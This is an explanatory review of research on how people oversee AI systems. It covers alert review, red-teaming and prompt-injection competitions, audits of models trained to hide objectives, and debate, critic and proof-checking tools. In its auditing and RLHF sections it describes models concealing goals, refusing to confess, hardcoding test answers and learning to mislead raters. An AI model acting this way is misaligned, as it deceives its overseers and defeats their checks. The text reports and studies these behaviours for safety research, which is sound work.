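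Between the two rounds, the company rewrote its instructions to proctors. It had originally told them to check the video for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. It removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an outside source, such as a second screen or a sheet of notes, and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious. Removing irregular typing was sensible because the alert was already based on typing. A proctor who looked for odd typing after such an alert could easily find some, but it wouldn't be independent evidence.

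We can calculate the proctors' d′ and criterion by counting a rejected fabricated alert as a hit and a rejected genuine alert as a false alarm.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| c | +0.67 | +0.29 |

The proctors became more willing to reject alerts, and apparently also better at telling which ones to reject. If only their willingness to reject (their criterion) had changed, the rise in rejections from 9% to 13% for genuine alerts would have come with a rise from 50% to about 58% for fabricated ones. Rejections of fabricated alerts rose to 71%, and the higher d′ reflects the additional increase.

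The gain in d′ is less certain than the gain in rejections. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the 0.34 increase, so the result is borderline and could be due to chance. The company also didn't randomly assign proctors to the old or new instructions. The two rounds took place several months apart and used different recordings. The test's content and appearance had also changed, and the proctors may have improved with practice in the meantime.

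Nobody verified the "genuine" alerts, which were the ones the detector raised in normal use. The detector wrongly flags about 1% of honest test-takers, so roughly 18% of its alerts would be false if about 4% of people copied and it caught all of them. If proctors rejected these false alarms as often as the fabricated ones, they would have rejected 9% of all genuine alerts under the old instructions (0.18 × 50%) and 13% under the new ones (0.18 × 71%) without rejecting any correct ones. Belzak and colleagues describe the increase as a possible drawback of the new instructions, but it may only reflect proctors correctly rejecting more false alarms.

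*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026), a talk about the experiment, reports that these proctors, who were not beginners, consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy checks but accepted half of the fabricated alerts. If most alerts in such checks are genuine, a proctor can score that well by upholding nearly every alert.

The proctors' decisions also varied with the test-taker's nationality. Under the old instructions, they rejected 68% of fabricated alerts about American, Canadian and French test-takers, 40% of those about Indians, and 18% of those about Chinese test-takers. Under the new instructions, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. About 70% of the proctors were from the Americas or Europe, and Belzak and colleagues suggest that this mismatch with the test-takers may explain the differences. If so, the differences partly reflect missing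 cultural knowledge, though prejudice about who cheats would produce the same pattern. Each group had only 15 to 30 test-takers per round, but the large rise for Chinese test-takers suggests that clearly requiring evidence can partly make up for reviewers' shortcomings.

Ortmann Lee also describes a problem with the buttons. When a detector reported headphones, the proctor had to choose whether to flag the session. If the object was a hearing aid, which the policy allowed, she had to choose no to avoid penalising the test-taker. The system could then record this as a detector error, even though the detector had correctly spotted something that looked like headphones. Asking separately whether the detection is correct and whether there is a violation would keep exceptions to the rules from counting as detection errors. Content moderators need the same two questions when a classifier correctly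 finds a slur in a post that condemns it.

### Telling reviewers that the advice comes from an AI

The proctors knew that their alerts came from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether such knowledge matters. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with only one right, which deserved 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

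When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Teachers who saw the AI label corrected it less, ending up 0.3 points (22%) further away after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate was imprecise. With either label, teachers ended up 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark in that case, so they corrected generous marks less than harsh ones.

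Lack of subject knowledge can't explain this, because a list on the screen showed which of the five answers were correct. Teaching experience made no significant difference to the effect. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers believing that the AI was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because they asked about the AI's competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

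People sometimes wrongly reject an AI's confident accusations, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study related to lie detection. Whether an AI label makes reviewers too trusting or too suspicious probably depends on the task and on what they think AI is good at. A platform could measure the effect on its own moderators by hiding the source of the flag, classifier or person, for a random share of posts.

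## Do skilled red-teamers or better tools find more flaws in AI systems?

Red-teamers search for inputs or situations in which an AI system misbehaves, whereas moderators rule on posts that arrive in a queue. A red-teamer usually has a goal, such as getting a medical assistant program to disclose another patient's records. She writes a message, reads the reply, changes the message and tries again. Auditors have the less specific task of examining a model that may have picked up an unwanted habit or aim in training and finding out what it is.

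In both jobs, people mostly fail because they never see the fault occur. Unlike a radiologist, who has the image even when they miss the tumour, a red-teamer who misses a flaw usually didn't think of the situation that would have exposed it.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what it shouldn't. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held that March and April, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, but the paper gives an average rate of 12.7%, calculated from user sessions.

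A low attack success rate can also make a system look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and files that an AI agent would read. Only 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

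The number of successful attacks doesn't show how many different flaws a red-teamer found. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an automated red-teamer that became very good at provoking offensive replies, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so many of its successes might have exposed the same flaw.

People also disagree about what a success is. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked reviewers to rate 1,000 attempts to make Anthropic's early models say something bad. Reviewers and attackers reached an agreement score of only 0.49 on whether an attempt had succeeded, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The competitions used stricter criteria and automatic judges, but some participants in the 2025 contest met the criteria as written without meeting their purpose. In one scenario,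 where the agent was not supposed to write French, the judges accepted a single French word repeated over and over. Dziemian and colleagues also found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

### A few people do most of the work

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to draw out harmful replies. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, though this doesn't show that they succeeded more often. Pay probably explains part of the imbalance, since most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations and some reused a template to get through more of them. But the researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, and some were clearly better than others.

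The later competition was just as lopsided. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the top 50 accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, they and everyone else succeeded at the same rate, about 3.2%, which suggests that the leaders had more successes because they tried more often.

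That conclusion is fragile, though. If the true shares were 86% of attempts and 90% of successes, the leaders would have succeeded in 3.3% of their attempts and everyone else in 2.3%, a considerable difference in skill. The 50 people with the most attempts may also not be the 50 with the most successes.

Participants also chose their own targets, and success rates ranged from 0.5% on the hardest model to 8.5% on the easiest. An expert who attacked only the hardest model could easily have a lower success rate than a beginner who attacked only the easiest. The expert's successes would also be more valuable, because attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from one of the weaker models worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

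The same data show signs of unusual ability. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of them each came from a single person. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds such an attack can repeat it with little further thought, so a person's success count depends on both the value of the idea and the time spent reusing it.

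In the 2025 competition, the average participant had about 31 successes. Gray Swan, the company that ran both contests, reports that one participant tied for first with 924 "unique breaks" and came fourth on speed, so at least four people had that score. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations. If a unique break means one combination, the leaders had beaten 95% of them and may have run out of targets. If they did, the contest was too easy to show who was best.

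Contests with a fixed set of puzzles show a similar gap. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes one in which 72 players, roughly a third of the field, solved all 11 challenges, while many others solved very few. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues found that 41% of the 1,674 users they studied on a practice platform run by their company, Dreadnode, never solved anything.

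### Talent, practice, effort or persistence

Persistence matters. On Dreadnode's platform, fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved about 49% of the challenges they tried. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and the most active made 37,698.

Giving up early doesn't fully explain why users failed. Users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, while those who failed spent 42. Solvers' times should be shorter because they stop once they succeed, but these figures give no sign that most people who failed gave up at once.

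To separate the explanations, organisers would have to control the choices they now leave to participants, for example by assigning models and scenarios at random and giving everyone the same number of attempts. If the gap between people then nearly disappeared, effort would explain most of it. If it remained among complete beginners, talent or general background would be the more likely cause. Organisers should also identify the top performers on one set of targets and compare them on another, because some leaders in any contest are just lucky.

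Measuring the effect of practice requires following the same people over time. Gray Swan's competition now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. If returning participants improve more than newcomers of similar initial ability, practice probably helps. Comparing returning participants with everyone else would be misleading, because people who did badly the first time are less likely to come back. The models and scenarios also change between rounds, so scores may rise only because the targets are easier.

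### Subject experts and general testers

Attacking a model and knowing a subject are separate skills. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their crowdworkers had. Some workers asked for dangerous information about weapons or drugs, and the researchers noted that nobody can judge such an answer without knowing the chemistry. A tester without that knowledge may count a frightening but useless answer as a success, or overlook a dry paragraph that would help someone do harm.

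General testers also overlook some kinds of flaws. The models had learned some programming, but in 38,961 attempts, no tester tried to get harmful code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that someone might have tried if they had recruited more domain experts. They also admitted that their instructions could have mentioned harmful code, so a better briefing might have filled this gap without experts.

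Knowledge of a language can matter more than skill at attacking. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) that extracting protected information from a model took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English but one simple question in Khmer. This is a single example, and it shows a weakness of the model more than a strength of the tester. A tester with translation software might have found the same flaw if she had thought to try Khmer.

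Some testers bring personal experience instead of professional knowledge. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people who had been targets of stereotyping made 82 attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and 52 succeeded. This 63% success rate is far above the rates in the competitions, but the models, goals and definition of success were all different. Measuring how much the testers' experience helped would require a matching group without that experience.

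The crowd in a large public exercise is likely to try things that a small team of specialists would not, even if each member is less skilled. A US pilot in 2024 enrolled 457 people, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), and a Singapore exercise covered bias in nine countries and languages. To compare general testers with specialists, researchers would need to give both groups the same model and the same number of hours, then have independent experts count the distinct, serious flaws each group found.

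### Four teams and a hidden objective

In the best-known test of auditing, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train such models, and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). Four teams who did not know about this objective then tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer can.

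The three teams with full access succeeded, and the fourth did not. Access plausibly made the difference, because training data can contain direct evidence of what a model has learned. Full access therefore raises what the first section called the information ceiling. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention another auditing exercise with a similar result, in which people with only ordinary access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

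But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. If access made no difference and the weakest team was always going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with ordinary access. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty, which was impossible with a three-to-one split. If eight teams had been divided evenly and four had failed, the chance that those four were exactly the ones with ordinary access would have been one in 70.

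Even with eight teams, the exercise would test only the effect of access. To measure the effect of skill, Marks and colleagues would have needed stronger and weaker teams with each kind of access. They could not swap the teams and repeat the exercise, because everyone knew the answer after the first attempt. Each repetition needs new auditors or a new model with a different hidden objective.

### Tools that work alone

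AuditBench avoids this problem by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which starts each audit with no memory of previous ones. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each audit.

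| Available to the agent besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same prompting tools, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

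The prompting tools were useless until another model operated them, partly because the agent often ignored them. One tool went unused in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Giving an auditor a tool therefore tests both how useful the tool is and how well the auditor uses it.

Other tools did harm by misdirecting the agent. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. After reading Petri's reports, the agent questioned the model directly only about a third as often as without them. This resembles the automation bias described in earlier sections, except that the overseer here is an AI agent.

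Sometimes the agent had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. In control-room terms, the operator lacked the knowledge to use a cue on the display. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the test answers into its code. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable parts pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

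Better tools can still make up for missing skill. On one group of models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 of 16 with either of two assisted prompting tools. But the gains depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group, no tool improved the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made it worse.

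These results are a limited guide to human auditors. The researchers varied the tools but not the agent, so the main comparison doesn't show which tools would help a more skilled auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as agents improve. The scoring was also generous, since one correct guess in ten counted as a success. An organisation that received nine wrong guesses with every correct one would still have to find out which was correct, and a real model may have no hidden behaviour at all.

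### People against automated attackers

Mulla and colleagues reported that automated attacks solved 69.5% of challenges and manual ones 47.6%. This difference is weaker evidence about how people compare with machines than it seems, because the researchers classified sessions partly by the number of requests. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used other methods to sort the rest. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

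If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, whoever made it, the chance of at least one success would be 8% in eight independent attempts and 99% in 472. The number of attempts alone could therefore produce a much bigger gap than the one on the platform. The people who automated their attacks had to be able to program, so they probably also differed from other users in skill.

The study recommends combining human creativity with automation, but its figures give only weak support for this. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of challenges, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed the two. People may well have turned to automation after failing by hand, in which case the mixed group had the harder challenges. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence for combining human and machine ideas. Its automated system succeeded 75% of the time with methods people devised,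 78% with methods it devised itself, and 82% with both.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. In an online competition, more than 500 participants together beat every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks beat none. Automated attacks that adjusted to the defence also succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, so being able to adapt seems to have mattered more than being human. The crowd also had an advantage of numbers, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one participant beat it.

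Automated attackers have improved since then, though not evenly. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that some earlier attackers, which learned by trial and error, never found a successful attack on the leading models and so had nothing to learn from. OpenAI has reported success with GPT-Red, an internal model that trains by playing against itself, but has not released the model or its training details. Comparisons between human and automated attackers can therefore go out of date within months, as either the attackers or their targets change.

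### What people still decide

An automated red-teamer needs instructions on what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions from one line to several hundred words long. The researchers then adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises to three kinds of harm, varying how specifically they described each harm. The same AI attacker used all 45 versions against five models.

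Attack success averaged about 13% for physical harm and 20% for psychological harm. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change in the AI model under attack multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The estimates are very rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five AI models, but they suggest that the kind of harm red-teamers look for can matter nearly as much as the model they test.

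Instructions that included examples of the target behaviour had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The examples may not have caused the difference, because the instructions were versions of five originals that also differed in other ways, and either all versions of an original had examples or none did. Still, rewriting instructions costs almost nothing, so it would be sensible to try several versions before paying for more attempts.

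Red-teamers can't show that a harm is absent if they never test for it. An AI system could list the harms to test for, and some already generate their own test cases, but the organisation still has to decide whether the list covers what its users and the public care about. To decide that, someone has to know how people will use the system, which a talented attacker may not.

Someone also has to judge the findings. Feffer and colleagues used another model to score more than 20,000 replies, too many for a small team to read in full. The scores only recorded whether the attacker got what it asked for, so a mildly unpleasant story and usable instructions for making a poison could each count as one success. In the 2025 competition, participants who disagreed with the automatic judges could appeal, first to a stronger model and finally to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. This appeals process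 would also suit a company's own red-teaming if the final reviewer knows enough about the subject to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

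## Can tools let people judge AI work beyond their own expertise?

An organisation can hire a chemist to judge an AI system's answers about chemistry, provided the chemist knows more than the system does. Such experts become scarcer as AI systems improve, and for some problems there may soon be none. The alternative is to give people tools that make up for what they don't know, such as an assistant that answers their questions, a critic that points out errors, or a program that checks proofs. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI work that is beyond the supervisor's own expertise.

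### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such tools while experts can still check the results. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The less expert group uses the tool to judge the AI's work, or to get good answers out of it, without help from the experts. The researchers score the results against the experts' answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues call this the inner loop in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method and run the test again.

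The natural measure of success is the share of the gap between novices and experts that the tool closes:

share closed = (novices with the tool − novices alone) ÷ (experts − novices alone)

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, provide numbers for an example. At Google DeepMind, they asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. On 280 difficult sentences, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People who also saw web search results and quotations that an AI had selected were right 73.3% of the time. The researchers took the verdicts of a set of high-quality raters as the right answers, so the expert score is 100% by definition, and the share closed is

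(73.3 − 69.3) ÷ (100 − 69.3) = 13%

That share depends on how good the experts are. If other experts agreed with the reference answers on only 90% of the sentences, the same four points would close 19% of the gap.

Closing a large share of the gap between novices and experts can also be misleading. Suppose novices are right 60% of the time, the AI 85% and experts 90%. Novices who accept every AI answer will close 83% of the gap without judging anything. Researchers therefore need to report how well the AI does alone, and how well people do on the items it gets wrong. In the Google experiment, the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, so copying it can't explain the improvement.

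Sandwiching also tests only three of the four combinations of expertise and tool access, because it leaves out experts who have the tool. It can show that a tool replaces some expertise, but not whether expertise would still help once everyone has the tool.

### Chat and debate

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest form of help, a conversation with an unreliable language model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. On both, people who could question the model did better than either unaided people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues called the method imperfect but surprisingly effective. They compared people with and without the assistant, so the study provides little evidence about whether more knowledgeable people would have needed it less.

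Debate gives the judge two advisers who argue for different answers. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. For example, if one debater says that a character left home after a quarrel, the other can quote the passage where she leaves to take a job. A judge who hasn't read the story can still see the contradiction.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with human debaters who had read a text from the QuALITY dataset and judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who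 had no help and no text. If a perfect reader would score 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap between the unaided score and a perfect one.

Those experiments created "experts" by hiding a document from everyone else. This design is convenient because the right answer is known and the judge's ignorance is easy to control. But once a debater quoted the right passage, the judges only needed to be able to read ordinary English, which they already could. Someone who knows no organic chemistry gains much less from an accurate quotation about a reaction mechanism.

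The consultancy comparison also puts the single adviser at an unusual disadvantage. The researchers had the consultant argue for the right answer only half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. That is a sensible test for a dishonest adviser, but most people who consult a current model get one that argues for what it considers right, and it usually is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments on whether consulting a model, or other simple strategies, would still give people the advantage that Bowman and colleagues had found. Both covered subjects where participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Neither found an overall advantage for the groups that received help. The paper's researchers knew of no published test in which a more elaborate procedure had helped human judges more than open consultation with a modern frontier model.

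*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before they heard any arguments, so that answers they already knew would not count as a success for debate. Human judges' scores rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Scores showed no real change among judges who heard a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). The form of help seems to have mattered, but the debate group started ten points lower, and a group that starts unusually low tends to rise anyway. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance. Judges who were less confident at the start benefited more.

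One round of debate may not be enough to help raters. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two AI arguments side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", and these raters did no better than those working alone. Their accuracy was about the same whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments. In the longer debates, an opponent can challenge a false claim and the judge can see how its defender responds.

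### Critics, and answers that please

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques pointing out faults in computer code. Some of its training data came from contractors who inserted bugs into code and described them. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than the contractors did.

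The AI critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Jain and colleagues point out that teams of a contractor and a critic did not catch more bugs than the critic alone. They caught about as many but reported fewer imaginary ones. So the contractors mainly reduced false alarms, which takes enough programming skill to tell a real bug from a plausible but false report.

Meanwhile, training can make a model's work harder to judge. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. This training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on QuALITY reading-comprehension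 questions and 18 on programming tasks.

This follows from how the training works. A rater who approves an answer rewards it whether it is correct or only looks correct in the time she has. Training therefore removes the errors she can see, while the rest remain or multiply. Neither the overseers' skills nor their interfaces had got worse in Wen's experiment. A test of overseers on last year's outputs can therefore overstate how well they will do on this year's, particularly if their own ratings helped train the new model.

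### What to show a fact-checker

The Google experiment compared more ways of presenting AI help than most experiments. The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of samples that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence.

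Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But people were better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with the AI's 60.5%. When the researchers used the AI's verdict for the confident cases and people's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The arithmetic explains why the gain is small, because people decided only 15% of the cases:

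0.15 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The researchers then gave ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, different amounts of the AI's output. One group saw none of it. The others saw combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, or the pair of opposing arguments. Only the display with search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict significantly improved average accuracy over working alone (p = 0.023).

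When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations scored 79.3%, and unaided raters scored 71.3%. When it was wrong, the scores were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right, but scored significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They deferred to the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its summary, evidence and rating could be wrong or misleading.

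A quotation from a web page is useful even if the AI has misread it, because the rater can still read it correctly, whereas a wrong verdict offers no such help. This fits with the results for radiologists and moderators in earlier sections, who also did badly when a machine's conclusion was wrong. The evidence for this one display is weaker than it looks, though, because nine kinds of help were compared with one unaided group. If the comparisons were independent and none of the help worked, the chance of at least one spurious result at the 5% level would be about 37%.

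Practice made a larger difference. In a later wave, the same pool of raters, now more experienced, judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations, which had partly made up for their lack of skill, no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences (p = 0.65). The full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

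The researchers did not randomly choose who got the practice, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Their headline result is that giving people the quotations raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but perhaps half of that gain was due to practice. The first figure comes from the earliest wave and the second from a later one, and once raters had more practice, the combined system reached 90.3% without quotations.

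### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to 3,957 items from eight collections. The tasks included spotting deception by AI models, recognising unsafe plans and judging biased answers. The study recruited 416 raters and used the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. People alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People and the model made some of their errors on different items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

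The study tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from just taking its top choice. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Share of items people got right | Alone | With help |
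|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided task, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people's gains of 7 and 12 points on the items the model got right offset their losses on the items it got wrong. The second and fourth rows matter more for oversight. In 1,000 items, people working alone would have corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors, while people given its candidate answers would have corrected about 71. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy could introduce the divided-task tool, record a two-point improvement, and lose many of the corrections it employs people to make.

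Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the result. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because a more capable group would normally do better on both kinds of item.

The details suggest why the help failed. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, few of the people who picked a listed answer chose the right one: 11% on a collection of lies told by AI models, and 16% on a collection about values in conversations. Shuffling the list was not enough to make people compare its entries properly. The divided task left people little to do. On a collection about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself.

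The assistant's access to information probably mattered too. Candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points on a fact-checking collection, where the assistant had no web search, whereas Google's most useful display showed search results. The study did not compare experts with novices or follow people as they practised, so it shows only that these forms of help changed which mistakes people made. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without a verdict, or asking people for a judgement before showing them advice. Asking for a judgement first had no overall benefit for the physicians listening to heart sounds, so it needs testing on each task.

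A second AI opinion would not easily replace the lost corrections. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). Even relatively inexpert people can be worth consulting if their mistakes differ from the model's, but a tool that leads them to make the same mistakes removes that advantage.

### A tool that checks every step

Mathematics has a better tool than any of these. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps for people to check by hand, so they use software such as Lean, a widely used program. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small central part of the program, called the kernel, then tests whether each step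 follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can run a formal proof through a checker such as Lean and learn whether it is valid. The tool replaces expertise for that one step of oversight, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the accompanying paper is. But the check can require a powerful computer. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores before the check could finish.

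A valid proof may still prove the wrong thing. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed because Lean doesn't check whether a statement matches what its author meant.

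That slip would be noticed, since nobody could prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3. No such number exists, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one- or two-line proof.

Anyone who knows both Lean and mathematics could spot either mistake in a couple of lines, but real statements can depend on thousands of lines. Axiom Math, an AI company, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that the theorem's statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that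 the definitions are right was that the proof works, since a wrong list would probably make the theorem false.

The label "checked in Lean" can also mislead people about what was checked. OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers in October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper and a successful check side by side could easily assume that they match. A better interface would put the formal statement next to the printed theorem, with a link to each definition. That would save an expert a lot of searching, but a lay reader still couldn't tell whether the two match.

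People also have to make this judgement more than once. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, draws on a project that connected two large libraries of formal mathematics. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, and an update can change what a definition means while everything still passes the checker. Guu calls the accumulation of unexamined definitions "semantic debt", and argues that a community has to rely on the mathematical judgement of the people who maintain its libraries.

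### What was left for the Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's system produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, along with a version for Lean. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. On 3 November 2026, a committee of five experts reported that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal and informal versions agreed.

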